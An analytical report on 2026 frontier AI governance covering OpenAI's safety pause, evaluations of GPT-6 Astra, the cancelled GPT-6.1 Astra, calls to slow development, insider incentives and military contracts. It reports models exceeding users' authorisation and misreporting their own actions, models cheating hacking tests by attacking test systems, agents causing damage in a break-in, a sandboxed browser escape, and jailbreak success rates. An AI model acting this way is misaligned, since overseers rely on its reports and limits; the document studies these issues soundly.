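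Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it wrote in *Path to Astra* that the two-week pause came after the break-in and was meant to strengthen its training systems. The break-in therefore probably mattered more than the company's statement to reporters suggested.

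Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer the browser was running on.

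OpenAI continued some training of Astra under tighter controls, although a strict reading of "halt further development" might have ruled that out. The company also sets the security standards, runs the tests and decides when it has done enough. The framework worked as a checkpoint that OpenAI could pass by improving its safeguards. It improved them substantially. In a test of tricks for obtaining forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though about one in twelve attempts still worked.

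OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That percentage happens to match the 2023 pledge, but the computing power committed to monitoring grows with the company. OpenAI also made monitoring a condition of training and testing its more capable models with tools, so a manager cannot save the computing power just by turning down another team's request.

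OpenAI estimated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. It had protected those products better than it had protected its own research. Launches probably encourage this, because customers and regulators judge a model when it comes out. These agents, however, did their damage during a test.

### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled it, and OpenAI confirmed the story the same day. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would handle without human help.

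Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back.

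These tests measured alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend, while the Critical rating measured what Astra could do. OpenAI could manage Astra's hacking skills by restricting access and blocking dangerous requests. Safeguards are harder to build around a model that misreports its own actions, because the people overseeing it rely partly on its reports.

GPT-6 Astra had also set a high standard. OpenAI had given models nearly impossible hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A successor slightly worse than Astra might have looked acceptable if OpenAI had compared it with Sol.

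| | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Launch on the planned date | Delay, then release | Cancel |
| Who could stop it | Chief executive; board | The same, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The same as for GPT-6 Astra |
| What the main tests measured | Dangerous abilities, including persuasion | Hacking ability | Honesty and staying within limits |
| What delay cost or would have cost | Publicity ahead of Google's conference | Weeks of research, plus the cost of new safeguards | An upgrade due in October |
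| Next major release | o1-preview, four months later | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about three weeks later | GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

OpenAI has also added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The test could block a model earlier in development, before anyone has promised customers a launch date.

OpenAI became more cautious even though it was probably under more commercial pressure in 2026. Anthropic had overtaken it to become the most valuable AI company, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the danger was also much easier to see. In the two-company example, the break-in would raise L, the loss a company expects from a disaster. The Foundation's safety committee could also halt releases, a power that did not exist in May 2024.

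Delay had also become less damaging to OpenAI because it was releasing models every few weeks, whereas a company that releases one major model a year loses a lot by cancelling it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and a replacement for the cancelled version arrived less than two months after the planned date. The decision still reflects well on OpenAI, but it does not show what the company would do if it had to go a year without responding to a rival.

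### What the chief executives asked for

In June, as they prepared their share offerings, OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a way to slow frontier development. Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending it, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon. OpenAI filed for its own offering, and Semafor reports that Altman called for an international body that could slow frontier development "when needed".

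The September appeals were more urgent. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI revealed an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, that had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The same day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because China would not join it.

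Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that weekend, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could catch up. *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) describes a three-step plan that would need coordination across the industry and between countries. Every leading company would have a team of outside evaluators to report incidents and check its safety measures, and Anthropic immediately committed to this.

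Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman also told Fortune, in an interview published on 12 September, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety".

Neither company stopped releasing models while it waited for an answer. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna within two weeks of Altman's reply. Anthropic had released new models in early September and told customers that its safeguards would interrupt them less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which was warning customers that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work. Anthropic's reduction could reflect more accurate filters rather than weaker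 protection.

Anthropic also changed its position on pausing. In mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September it had announced new controls and temporary pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

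Amodei's proposals became more specific in November. The headings in Mowshowitz's review list five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would be a far greater burden on Anthropic than outside evaluation would.

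### Sincerity, positioning and public alarm

The chief executives may have sincerely wanted outside rules. An honest executive in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for a common rule and keep launching products until it took effect, so the new releases are weak evidence that they were insincere.

The sacrifices OpenAI made without a common rule are better evidence that its concern was real, as are some public statements by staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both statements were awkward coming from a senior employee two months before a share sale.

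Critics saw the appeals as a way to gain advantage over rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported suspicions that Anthropic's warnings were partly meant to build excitement before its share offering. It also noted that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused the company of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the industry it is meant to govern. Anthropic rejects the charge.

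A slowdown could help a leader keep its lead, but Altman and Musk supported one while they were behind, perhaps hoping it would hold Anthropic back. If critics can explain support from the leader and from its followers equally well, support alone is weak evidence of motive. The details of each proposal are better evidence. Anthropic's June offer would have required nothing of it unless every rival cooperated, which fits well with the view that it was seeking a competitive advantage. The promise to admit outside evaluators fits that view less well, because it took effect whatever rivals did.

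Altman cited safety to explain the delay to OpenAI's share offering, but this is also weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI had aimed for the second half of 2026. According to The Decoder, the New York Times had already reported that the company was leaning towards 2027. Advisers had recommended waiting because technology markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had performed poorly after its offering. OpenAI was also making heavy losses, ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled, and Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Safety may have been a further reason, but OpenAI would probably have waited anyway.

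The last possible explanation is that the companies were responding to public alarm. A photograph in Huo (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, shows demonstrators marching through San Francisco in July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". In August, Altman told TIME that "people are pretty negative on AI" and that OpenAI had made some missteps, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Public alarm helps explain why the companies spoke more urgently after the summer, but it does not explain where the idea came from, since both had proposed a coordinated slowdown before the march and the break-in.

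The dates suggest that concern about safety became a more important motive over time. In June, the companies made conditional proposals that required little of them while they were preparing to sell shares, and positioning could explain most of that. After July, OpenAI held back training and cancelled a model without waiting for its rivals, which is harder to explain without real concern about safety. The companies' lobbying during the same period is another test of their motives. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and then paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

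## People inside AI companies: why they stay, object or leave

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its staff tested the model and found it less honest than its predecessor. Such decisions depend on staff noticing problems and speaking up, and on someone with authority listening. Many people in the field are worried. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

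That survey was not limited to company staff, and there is little systematic evidence about people inside the frontier companies. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect whistleblowers in AI, worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of insiders, but it does not use the answers to compare companies. Most of the detailed evidence comes instead from people who work on fairness, privacy and similar questions at technology companies.

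### What staff told researchers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked alone, and eleven volunteered outside their official jobs. Their employers mostly acted after bad publicity or under legal pressure. Some staff had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

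Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops. They found that product teams were rarely openly hostile to ethics staff. The teams usually said they were happy to help, but then often ran out of time. The researchers call this decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policies and what its people do or achieve. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and problems "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

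Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers of all kinds whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 replies and interviewed 21 respondents. The scope of a concern strongly affected whether it was resolved. When one engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated thoroughly and fixed it. Another suggested that an app should track workers only while they were on the building site, and his manager agreed about the privacy problem but said the change was too much work. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the whole business but expected the founders to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess," so he saw no point in telling them.

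An AI company will probably react similarly. A model that misreports its actions is a faulty product, so the company has its own reasons to listen to the person who finds the fault. Someone who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence is more like the engineer at the payday lender.

The most recent study, Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), tries to connect these experiences to competition. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents. Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where a company keeps its ethics teams and principles but they no longer affect its decisions. He argues that competition contributes to this by shortening reviews and leaving ethics staff with only an advisory role.

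The description fits the interviews, but the study is weak evidence about the cause. Frimpong interviewed nobody and chose four companies that all faced strong competition and public controversy. A company under little competition might have had the same problems. He also found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, but still treated Microsoft as an example of the same risk.

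None of this work shows how common such problems are, because Widder and colleagues' respondents volunteered and the other interviewers relied heavily on referrals. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a larger survey, from 2024, of 421 software developers. Over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as one for monitoring citizens. The survey covered developers in general, and safety researchers at a frontier company may find it easier to object because they have more status and are harder to replace.

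### Launch dates, targets and product teams

Companies often judge staff by a few numbers. Ali and colleagues often heard about "North Star" metrics, the figures a company most wants to raise, such as revenue or monthly users. Promotions depended on them. An intern at a company that earned its money from user engagement said his team had to prove that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He didn't see anyone manage it. The team needed firm evidence about harm that had not happened yet, while the losses from limiting the feature appeared in the metrics immediately.

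Ethics staff tried to produce numbers of their own, with mixed results. Engineers who were given tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said existing measures missed the value of their work, and volunteers struggled to explain it in their performance reviews. A clear pass mark helps because a safety team can point to a failed test instead of having to win an argument. OpenAI's alignment test for internal use gives its staff something like this. But a pass mark can also become a target, so that people stop looking for dangers the test doesn't measure.

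Objections are more disruptive when they come late in development. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before launch, when any serious change meant missing the date. Executives had set many of those dates to impress investors with frequent new products. An objection that would have delayed work by a week at the design stage could hurt a quarter's results by the end. OpenAI's testers were in this position in May 2024, when they had about a week to test GPT-4o.

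Ethics staff also depended on the people whose work they were checking. Product managers controlled the time, the data and most of the money, so anyone who wanted a fairness test had to stay on good terms with them. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she was supposed to contact engineers, but not too often. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. A researcher in Widder and colleagues' study, who feared that a system for identifying faces would lead to surveillance, also made a practical argument. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person, by arguing that the team was too small for anything harder.

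These tactics are sensible, but they work only when the safer choice also suits the product. Several people told Ali and colleagues about cases where the right answer was not to use AI at all, and nobody can present that to a product team as a way to improve its product. The tactics also depend on personal relationships, which a reorganisation can suddenly end. The intern, for example, had three bosses in three months.

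Giving employees authority would reduce this dependence. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held on their findings, participants recommended that people at several levels of a company have a veto. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's safety committee has a veto at the top, but an employee lower down still has to persuade the committee to use it.

### Shares and sincere misjudgement

Frontier companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that "vest", meaning employees receive them in stages as long as they stay. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months. If an employee's shares vest at a rate of $2.4 million a year (an invented figure), each additional month at the company is worth $200,000. Someone who is unsure whether to resign can keep putting off the decision for another month without ever deciding to stay for good.

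Shares may also change what people believe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, in November 2025 and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He accepted that owning shares might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. A reader asked why he was taking the shares at all, since his job might require him to judge whether a model was safe. An Anthropic employee answered that shares had little effect on their own decisions, and that they could hardly remember thinking about their shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Someone else replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

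Experiments support that reply. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), asked pairs of people to negotiate a settlement over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured rider and the other the driver being sued. Both read the same evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for an accurate guess. The riders guessed much higher amounts than the drivers. Some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence, and their guesses were closer together. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of those who had known from the start.

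This suggests that people become biased while taking in the evidence, so telling them to be objective afterwards may come too late. An AI company's evaluators are like the people who knew their side from the start, because they already own shares when they read the test results.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman put participants in an auditor's position by having them value a company for someone with an interest in the answer, such as its buyer or seller. Participants' public valuations favoured the side they represented. Their private estimates did too, even when the researchers paid them to be accurate, so they seem to have believed their own valuations through motivated reasoning.

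The stakes in both experiments were small, and the participants had no professional reputation to lose. A safety researcher has more reason to be careful but also far more money at risk. Having some evaluators who own no shares in the company would help, although they would still have colleagues who did. The employee who answered Carlsmith's reader thought social circles distort people's judgement much more than shares do, and guessed that the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered ten times as much.

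### Loyalty and the fear of losing a job

Several engineers told Widder and colleagues that a friendly boss made it harder to object. One found objecting easier when he worked remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion. People with savings or no dependants felt freer to object. An engineer whose father had died could afford to act because of the life insurance. Those on American work visas could be forced to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Others feared for their reputations. A director told one man who raised a concern that the sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over".

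Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised backgrounds often felt these risks most, and were also among those who cared most about the work. A white man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong near a launch. He saw no protection for himself and thought he was too junior to tell teams to stop.

At frontier AI companies, many people are also loyal to a mission. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. An employee who believes rivals are reckless can think that objecting helps them. Hirschman thought loyal members try harder to improve an organisation before they leave it. That is probably true of Anthropic's staff too, but loyalty to the safest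 company in a race can also give them a reason to help it win.

### Exit agreements and protection for whistleblowers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. The news site Vox revealed that anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

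Altman apologised after the Vox report and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. He said he had not known about the threat to vested shares, but Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so this does not prove that he intended to silence people. Whatever he intended, a former employee with $2 million in shares who saw a 10% chance of losing them faced an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking publicly, even if OpenAI never enforced the clause.

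Carlsmith writes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, used to have secret agreements that barred criticism, but has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

Legal protection has improved since then, though it has gaps. Traditional whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model may be legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring large frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report it internally. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify. It protects reports to managers with the right authority, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not posts on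 social media.

Companies' own policies fill some of the gaps. In 2025, campaigners wrote in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* that five of the six companies they targeted had not published theirs. That November, four companies said their policies protected people who reported in good faith without being certain of a violation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company rules.

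Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels. Employees can't tell much from a published whistleblowing policy about how managers will treat the first person to use it. AIWI advises people to get legal help before they raise a concern, even internally, because their options depend on what they have signed and what they have already reported.

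### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a post that more than 100 million people saw within days. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

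He thought that Anthropic's safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of faking the work. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. His warning was therefore mostly a forecast, and outsiders cannot check it against a particular incident.

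Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company as well. Most researchers who gave similar warnings when they resigned from other companies had been there for years and had presumably received their shares. But someone who leaves after four months has seen less of how a company behaves.

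Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after publicly putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. In the same post, a reply saying that "Jacob is correct here", he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the company was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI with consequences as bad as extinction, though that question had no ten-year limit. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

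The two men's jobs may explain their different choices better than their characters do. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability. If he thought that capabilities were advancing too quickly, his own work was part of the problem. Hubinger runs the team that works to make models safer. The two could agree on how great the danger was and still make different choices.

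Their responses also strengthened each other. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. This time a senior employee confirmed the central claim on the record, so the company could hardly dismiss it as a former employee's complaint. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

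Coxon ended with a question for his former colleagues. Should they put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions?

### If someone else would do the job

The replaceability argument is that "it's happening anyway". Altman used it in 2015 as a reason for starting an AI laboratory. For an employee, its strength depends on how likely the company is to find a replacement and on what the employee achieves by staying.

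Suppose a job causes 10 units of harm (the numbers are invented), and the person who holds it has enough influence to prevent 2 of them. If they stay, the job causes 8 units. If they leave, the company finds a replacement with probability r. A replacement would cause the full 10 units, and without one the work would not get done, so the expected harm from leaving is 10 × r.

| Chance of a replacement (r) | Harm if the employee stays | Expected harm if they leave | Effect of staying |
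|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 unit less harm |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | No difference |
| 0.6 | 8 | 6 | 2 units more harm |

At r = 0.6, a replacement is more likely than not, but staying still does more harm than leaving. If the employee had no influence, staying would cause 10 units of harm and could never be better than leaving, only equal to it if a replacement were certain. An employee who argues that someone else would do the work therefore also needs to show that they are changing something by staying.

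Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the replacement is less skilled and adds only 8 units of harm, leaving at r = 0.9 leads to 7.2 units, which is better than the 8 from staying. If the replacement is more reckless and adds 12 units, leaving leads to 10.8, and staying is much better. If the employee left and did other work that prevented 1.5 units of harm, leaving in the original example would lead to 7.5 units instead of 9, and would again be better than staying.

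Widder and colleagues collected cases for and against the idea that one person can stop a project by refusing to work on it. One engineer turned down a contract on ethical grounds and the company hired someone else. He thought afterwards that he might have done better to take the contract and do the job badly. In another case, a client cancelled a project after a contractor resigned. A third engineer was the only competent software developer on a project and doubted that it could have gone ahead without him.

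Leading AI researchers may be fairly hard to replace, because companies compete for a small pool of people with the right skills. But this is probably changing, because a company can more easily manage without any one person when AI models write most of its code and do a growing share of its research. Staff who threaten to resign may therefore have more power now than they will in two years.

The calculation also shows how Coxon and Hubinger could both be right. Suppose Hubinger's job adds 3 units of harm, by helping Anthropic build and sell better models, and prevents 6. Staying then reduces harm by 3 units overall, and leaving is not better at any value of r unless he could do more good elsewhere. But these estimates would usually come from the person whose salary, shares and friendships depend on the answer, and who could reach the wrong conclusion by overestimating their influence by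 one unit. In the original example, preventing 1 unit instead of 2 would make staying no better than leaving at r = 0.9.

### When hundreds of people reason alike

Suppose that 500 employees do the same calculation. Each assumes that the others will stay, takes r to be 0.9 and decides to stay. Together they cause 500 × 8 = 4,000 units of harm.

If all 500 left at once, the company would find it harder to replace them. Suppose the chance of filling each vacancy fell to 0.3. The expected harm would then be 500 × 10 × 0.3 = 1,500 units, compared with 4,000 if everyone stayed. All 500 staying therefore causes 2,500 more units of harm than all 500 leaving, even though each employee was right that leaving on their own would add 1 unit.

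In the two-company race, going fast was the better choice whatever the other company did, but here an employee's better choice depends on what colleagues do. For an employee who expects everyone else to leave, r is 0.3 and leaving is better, because it results in 3 units of harm while staying results in 8. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes. The employees lack assurance that enough others will leave. If r fell steadily from 0.9 for one departure to 0.3 for 500, a joint departure would begin to reduce harm at a little over 80 people. A pledge to leave only if 100 colleagues do the same would therefore avoid most of the risk of acting alone.

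The employees may also be counting the same influence more than once. Each of the 500 believes they prevent 2 units of harm, for a total of 1,000. But if they are all arguing for the same safety test, together they might prevent only 400 units, or 0.8 each. At r = 0.9, the average employee would then do slightly more harm by staying than by leaving.

A mass departure has dangers that the example leaves out. The most worried people would probably leave first, which would make the company less cautious. Some would take their skills to a rival. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, where their work would have continued.

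Staff can also act together without leaving. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) documented 150 collective actions by technology workers and argued that staff can counterbalance a company's drive for growth and profit. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees thought that managers would give way if they expected to lose a large group of employees. Only one person in that study had tried to organise a union, and he had tried alone.

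In July 2026, staff at several frontier companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It lists 1,171 employees as signatories, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could control the results. They noted that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole field.

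So many people signed that each could speak at little personal risk, and they asked nothing of their employers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, both signed, and both companies had called for something similar in June. The statement is good evidence that concern is widespread, including among senior staff, but weaker evidence that staff would oppose their own company when it mattered.

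### The best case for staying

Carlsmith makes the best case for working at a frontier AI company, partly because he accepts so many of the objections to it. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic might be the cause. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the ordinary benefits of superintelligence do not justify building it with current knowledge, and the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway.

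He took the job because a frontier company can do some useful things that outsiders cannot. Its staff can study the most capable models before release, publish evidence of danger and show other companies how to test for it. His role was to help decide what character and values Anthropic should try to give Claude, which suited his background. Even a long pause in AI development would only delay the danger unless someone learned how to make AI safe. He thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also believes that a job can be worth doing even at a company that does more harm than good.

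Carlsmith applies the problem of many people reasoning alike to whole companies. If every developer would stop when the others did, Anthropic should perhaps act on the rule it wants them all to follow. But some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so he does not think Anthropic should shut down alone. This answer is reasonable for a company facing rivals it cannot influence, but less convincing for employees of one company, who can talk to each other and often share the same doubts. Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, and admits that he adds to the problem by joining.

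He tried to protect his judgement before he started. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself, although the company must approve anything about his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. If the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

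These precautions address several of the pressures that staff described to researchers, but not all. Carlsmith still took the shares, and he did not name a decision by Anthropic that would make him resign. He was also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would be very expensive, which is when an insider's influence would matter most. But he published his views before he joined, when he had no shares in Anthropic, so others can compare them with what he writes after a few years there.

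## Military contracts: Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the best-known case of AI staff changing their employer's mind, thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon project in 2018, and the company left it and published principles that ruled out building weapons. Google dropped that exclusion in 2025. A year later, Anthropic's own leaders refused to let the Pentagon use their models for two purposes, and the government responded with penalties that went far beyond cancelling a contract.

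### Google's exclusion of weapons

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use software to pick out objects in drone footage, a job analysts had been doing by eye. Google supplied software and technical help. When other Google employees found out in early 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June, managers announced that Google would not renew it. Pichai then published AI principles in which he promised that Google would not design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

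Giving way cost Google little at the time. It valued the contract at about $9 million, in a year when its parent company took in more than $130 billion. Losing a few dozen machine-learning specialists could easily have cost more than the contract was worth, although managers had hoped that much larger contracts would follow. Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, which is consistent with the replaceability argument.

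On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded uses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Its situation had changed in several ways:

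| | 2018 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military market | A small pilot project, with hopes of more | A share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and growing demand for AI models |
| Rivals | Amazon and Microsoft sought military cloud work; nobody yet sold general-purpose models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defence customers |
| Staff | Scarce specialists whom managers were afraid to lose | Large layoffs in 2023; about 50 dismissals in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with Israel |
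| Stated view of national security | Google would help armed forces, but not with weapons | Democracies had to lead in AI, and companies should help them |

Direct income from AI contracts explains only part of the change. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, less than 0.1% of Google's annual revenue. The government's goodwill was worth much more to Google, because the government also buys cloud services and its lawyers were then asking a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

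Hassabis and Manyika may also have meant what they wrote. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI persuaded many people in the industry that democracies needed better military technology. But Google won its share of the cloud contract in December 2022, so it was already rebuilding its military business two years before it published this argument.

Staff tried again in April 2026, when more than 600 asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. That was about a seventh as many as in 2018, though the workforce had more than doubled. According to press reports that week, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The two sides reportedly wrote that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but Google received no right to veto a lawful operation.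 By then, Anthropic had already faced serious consequences for insisting on such limits.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic let military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means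 of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

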